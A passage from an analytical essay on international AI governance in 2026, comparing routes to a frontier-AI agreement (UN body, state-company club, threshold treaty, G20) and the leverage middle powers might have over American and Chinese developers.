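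Governments agreed with one another less than the briefers did. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China's representative called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls, and wanted dialogue to proceed by consensus among governments, which would leave companies out.

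The American position was the bluntest. Michael Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI "or to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press). He had also rejected global governance in New Delhi. This time the heads of two leading American developers had just asked for international rules in the same room, but their appeal evidently did not change his position.

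### Four routes

The table sets out where the eighteen, the United States and China stand on each way of reaching an agreement.

| Route | Position of the eighteen | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN institution | 10 agreed to explore one | Opposes new structures | Supports cooperation in general terms |
| Club of states and companies | 6 signed the Paris Call | Took part but did not sign; American companies signed | Not a signatory |
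| Treaty triggered by a capability threshold | 17 accepted the idea of thresholds | Signed the Seoul ministers' promise in 2024 | Did not sign it |
| G20 deal | 13 are members | Member | Member |

#### A UN institution

Setting up a UN body is easier than getting inspectors into a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, because the General Assembly can create one by vote. In February 2026, 117 states voted to appoint the scientific panel's members over American opposition. Inspectors would need the host state's consent, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does to inspect nuclear sites. The Security Council could in principle require states to admit them, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto such a requirement, and two of them have now told the Council that they don't want international controls of this kind.

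*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. A body like that, or the existing UN panel, could define incidents and publish test methods without inspecting anyone. That would cover the access clause and much of the incident clause, but verification would have to wait.

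#### A club with companies in it

A club can move much faster. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told Zeff and colleagues that he had texted Carney to ask whether Canada would join the Norwegian plan and got a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." That speed is a good argument for clubs, but it also shows that a country can sign on with little deliberation.

The Paris Call goes further because companies signed it too. In the text the Government of the Netherlands published, the signatories committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". That phrase could matter more than the rest, because a small state can't write its own standard for frontier models but could recognise Britain's or the EU's. If all nine states on the Dutch list recognised the same standard, the companies that signed would face a single set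 of tests in nine countries without anyone negotiating a treaty.

Companies can't be parties to an ordinary treaty between states, so their promises bind them only through national law, contracts or fear of embarrassment. Google and Meta have not signed. An American company is also likely to break its promises to foreign governments when its own government objects. In September 2026, after the White House reportedly asked developers to hold back new models, Britain's AI Security Institute lost access for 17 days.

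#### A treaty with a trigger

States could also sign a treaty now with duties that begin only when a model reaches a defined capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Governments may find it easier to accept a limit before such a model exists and before they know whose companies the limit would hurt most.

Thresholds for severe risk have more support among the eighteen states than any other demanding idea. Fifteen signed the Seoul ministers' promise to identify them. Norway and South Africa did not, but they signed the Call for Control, which mentions "capability thresholds". Only Brazil has accepted neither. But no government has defined a threshold in any of these texts, so seventeen states have agreed to the idea without specifying what the thresholds would be.

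The example that illustrated Martin's argument about joining institutions can also show how a delayed duty affects what a signature reveals. In it, cooperation was worth 4 to a reliable state and cheating was worth 2 to an unreliable one, so an entry cost between 2 and 4 attracted only reliable states. If the treaty's duties would cost a state 10 once they began, the expected cost of signing is 10 times the probability that a model ever crosses the threshold.

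- If states think that probability is below 20%, the expected cost is under 2 and both kinds of state sign.
- Between 20% and 40%, only reliable states sign.
- Above 40%, nobody signs.

Although the numbers are invented, the trend they illustrate is real. Many countries will sign an agreement whose trigger looks remote, but their signatures reveal little, and support will shrink as models approach the trigger. This is one reason to sign early.

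But the calculation wrongly assumes that an unreliable state expects to bear the cost of 10. A state that plans to ignore its duties when the time comes expects to bear no cost, so it will sign whatever the probability is. The treaty separates reliable states from unreliable ones only if someone can check compliance after the trigger. Someone also has to decide that a model has crossed the threshold, and a developer close to it would have a reason to test less. A trigger therefore postpones the verification problem, and drafters who use one to avoid a verification clause will face that problem when the threshold is crossed, which is the worst time to solve it.

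Ratification requirements can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 still isn't in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states and some have not ratified. A threshold treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China could be blocked in the same way.

#### Britain's plan for the G20

Like the UN, the G20 already includes the United States and China, and Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that his government would make controlling AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz). Britain was still pursuing the idea after the Paris meeting in November, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a draft or explained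 what the standards would require.

The G20 suits the plan in one respect, because its membership covers all eight middle powers that were missing from the Call for Control at its launch, including Britain itself. But five of the ten that signed are not members (Kenya, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the Emirates), and of the three states that have accepted all five clauses, only Canada has its own seat. The Netherlands is represented through the EU, and Norway would need an invitation.

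G20 leaders act by consensus, so the United States could remove anything it disliked. Kratsios objected to new governance structures, but a shared standard for testing or classifying incidents would not need any. The Americans endorsed the New Delhi Declaration once it contained no UN body and no duties. A G20 text on standards might therefore get through if Britain leaves out the verifying institution, but those cuts could produce another declaration that almost anyone can sign. That would be awkward for Britain, which refused to sign in Paris in 2025 because the text lacked "practical clarity".

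Britain has started to connect its plan to Norway's. Their joint statement of 12 November 2026, published by the Cabinet Office, pairs Britain's AI Security Institute with AI Norway for exchanges on testing and on the abilities and risks of advanced systems. The two ministers also want dialogue towards "more complementary and interoperable" AI governance. They did not mention the G20, the Call for Control, thresholds or verification, and everything in the statement depends on available resources. The statement makes a joint position more likely but does not commit either government to any clause of an agreement.

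Another opportunity is the next summit in the main AI series, which Switzerland is due to host in Geneva in 2027, the year of Britain's G20 presidency. A summit can include Kenya, Norway and Singapore without special arrangements, and a state that objects can decline to sign, whereas in the G20 it can block agreement. But hosts have changed the subject each time, from frontier risk at Bletchley to access in New Delhi. Switzerland is not on the Call's launch list or the published lists for the Paris Call, so supporters of those texts can't assume that it will take them up.

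### What influence could middle powers have?

#### Brokers

One theory is that middle powers can certify AI models that rivals won't let each other inspect. The United States won't let Chinese inspectors examine its companies' models, and China won't accept American inspectors. A third country with skilled testers could run agreed tests and report only whether the model passed, keeping its weights and design secret. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered something like this when he called Britain an "honest broker".

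Even an imperfect certifier can be enough for a state to cooperate. In the earlier example of Martin's argument, a state cooperated only if it put the chance that its partner was reliable above 60%. Suppose it starts at 40%, and the certifier passes 95% of states that comply and 20% of those that cheat. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the estimate to 76%, which is enough. A pass would still be enough if the certifier passed up to about 42% of cheating states, but if it passed 60% of them, the estimate would rise only to about 51%.

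Each side has to believe those rates, which is difficult. Britain has the best testers among the eighteen, but it is an American treaty ally and shares intelligence with Washington through the Five Eyes. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that Britain's institute would give an American model a failing result, and the 17 days without access suggest that it couldn't always examine one. Singapore has closer relations with both sides, but it belongs to Pax Silica. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO, but it isn't known for testing frontier models.

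Supporters of brokerage can reply that the tests matter more than the tester's nationality. If the international network of evaluation bodies published its methods, and a mixed team from, say, Singapore, Britain and Brazil ran them side by side, a biased result would be easier to spot. This would work for tests that others can repeat, but less well for the most sensitive ones, on weapons and cyberattacks, because nobody will publish those in full.

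#### Partners with their own frontier models

A second theory is that middle powers can gain influence by pooling computing power, money and researchers to train their own frontier models, which would give them something the two leaders want. Brookings has urged Japan, South Korea and European countries to share the cost of large training runs. The UK–Norway statement is a small step in that direction. The ministers want to explore commercial hosting for national computing and tests of new AI chips from either country, but they did not propose to train a model together.

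The usual objection is that American companies spend far more on AI than European governments do. The pool would probably also run on American chips, as Japan's planned cluster will, so an export order could stop it. Its supporters answer that it doesn't need to match the leaders. A model some months behind could still serve hospitals and ministries if a supplier withdrew, and would give governments first-hand knowledge of how to test one.

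That is a good argument for independence, but another developer near the frontier is another company to inspect and another competitor in the race that Støre and Stubb want to bring under control. A government with its own frontier model would also be a less credible broker, because it would have a stake in the results it certifies. Governments can't easily both build frontier models and certify results, and if they have to choose, certification seems the better use of a small budget, since a testing institute costs a tiny fraction of a frontier training run.

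Delangue gave the Security Council a third option, wider use of open-source tools, so that abilities and control are not concentrated in a few companies or countries. This would be cheaper than pooling, but it would make shutdown harder because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

#### The sceptics

Other analysts doubt the whole strategy, including Anton Leicht, whose definition of a middle power was the starting point for Schwab and colleagues. The record of signatures gives sceptics plenty of evidence. Governments have repeatedly signed texts without agreeing on a single threshold, and South Africa signed a call for mandatory testing while it had no provisions on general-purpose AI. Leaders who use up goodwill in Washington on declarations may have less of it left when they need chips or access to a model, which the export order of June 2026 showed they can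 lose overnight.

If only the most advanced economies outside the United States and China count as middle powers, as Leicht proposes, then Kenya no longer qualifies, and the Call for Control loses part of its claim to represent every region. The remaining countries are mostly rich American allies, which have more to bargain with but also more to lose from a quarrel.

Signing declarations has so far done very little damage to middle powers' relations with Washington. Ten American treaty allies signed an average of three of the four recent texts that Washington declined, and there is no public evidence that it punished any of them. The preparatory work on testing and incidents would also be useful if Washington changed its mind, as it did about international AI texts between 2024 and 2025. The sceptics' best answer is that the lack of punishment shows only that the texts were harmless. An agreement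 that put real duties on American companies would be the first test of American tolerance, and the draft State Department letter on "duplicative initiatives" suggests that this tolerance may be limited.

### An agreement without the United States and China

All of these theories face the same objection. Companies in two countries build nearly all the frontier models, and neither government has signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Norway and Kenya could agree on every clause without slowing any training run. Støre is well aware of the problem. He told Zeff and colleagues that, in the American president's view, the only thing that matters is "beating China in the competition".

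Supporters reply that middle powers control things that the developers need, starting with customers. Suppose a company makes 100 units of profit from a model, 25 of them in a group of countries. If the group demands tests and incident reports that cost the company 5, the company will comply. If the group demands that it stop training the next model, at a cost of 60, the company will leave those markets and lose the 25. The figures are invented, but they show why control over access to customers can secure testing and reporting, and perhaps shutdown mechanisms, without securing a limit on development.

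Customers' leverage has legal force mainly in Europe, since the EU's AI Office is the only evaluation body in the study by Schwab and colleagues that can act on its findings. As an exporter, the United States also has some reason to listen to its buyers, and Kratsios told the Security Council that it wants its allies and partners to "share in the benefits of this technology". Customers have little leverage over Chinese developers that give their models away, because anyone can download the models without buying them.

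Supply chains would give middle powers stronger leverage. The processors that train frontier models depend on Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials, and without them the training would eventually stop. But all three governments have joined Pax Silica, which aims to keep those supplies reliable for its members. The Netherlands signed both 2026 texts on frontier risk, Japan signed one and South Korea signed neither. All three also rely on American protection, so a threat to withhold supplies from American companies would be hard to believe. Withholding them from China is more plausible, but China would then see the agreement as an American project and have less reason to join.

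Testing standards are the least dramatic form of leverage and probably the most usable. A company that has to pass a test for one large market has little reason to design a different test for the next, so whoever writes a workable standard first may set it for many other markets. This requires no threats and no American signature, but it works only if companies sell their models. Foreign governments have no sales to block when a developer uses a system only in its own laboratory. The companies that signed in Paris promised that their shutdown mechanisms would cover internal use, but governments outside the countries where those companies train their models have no way to check.
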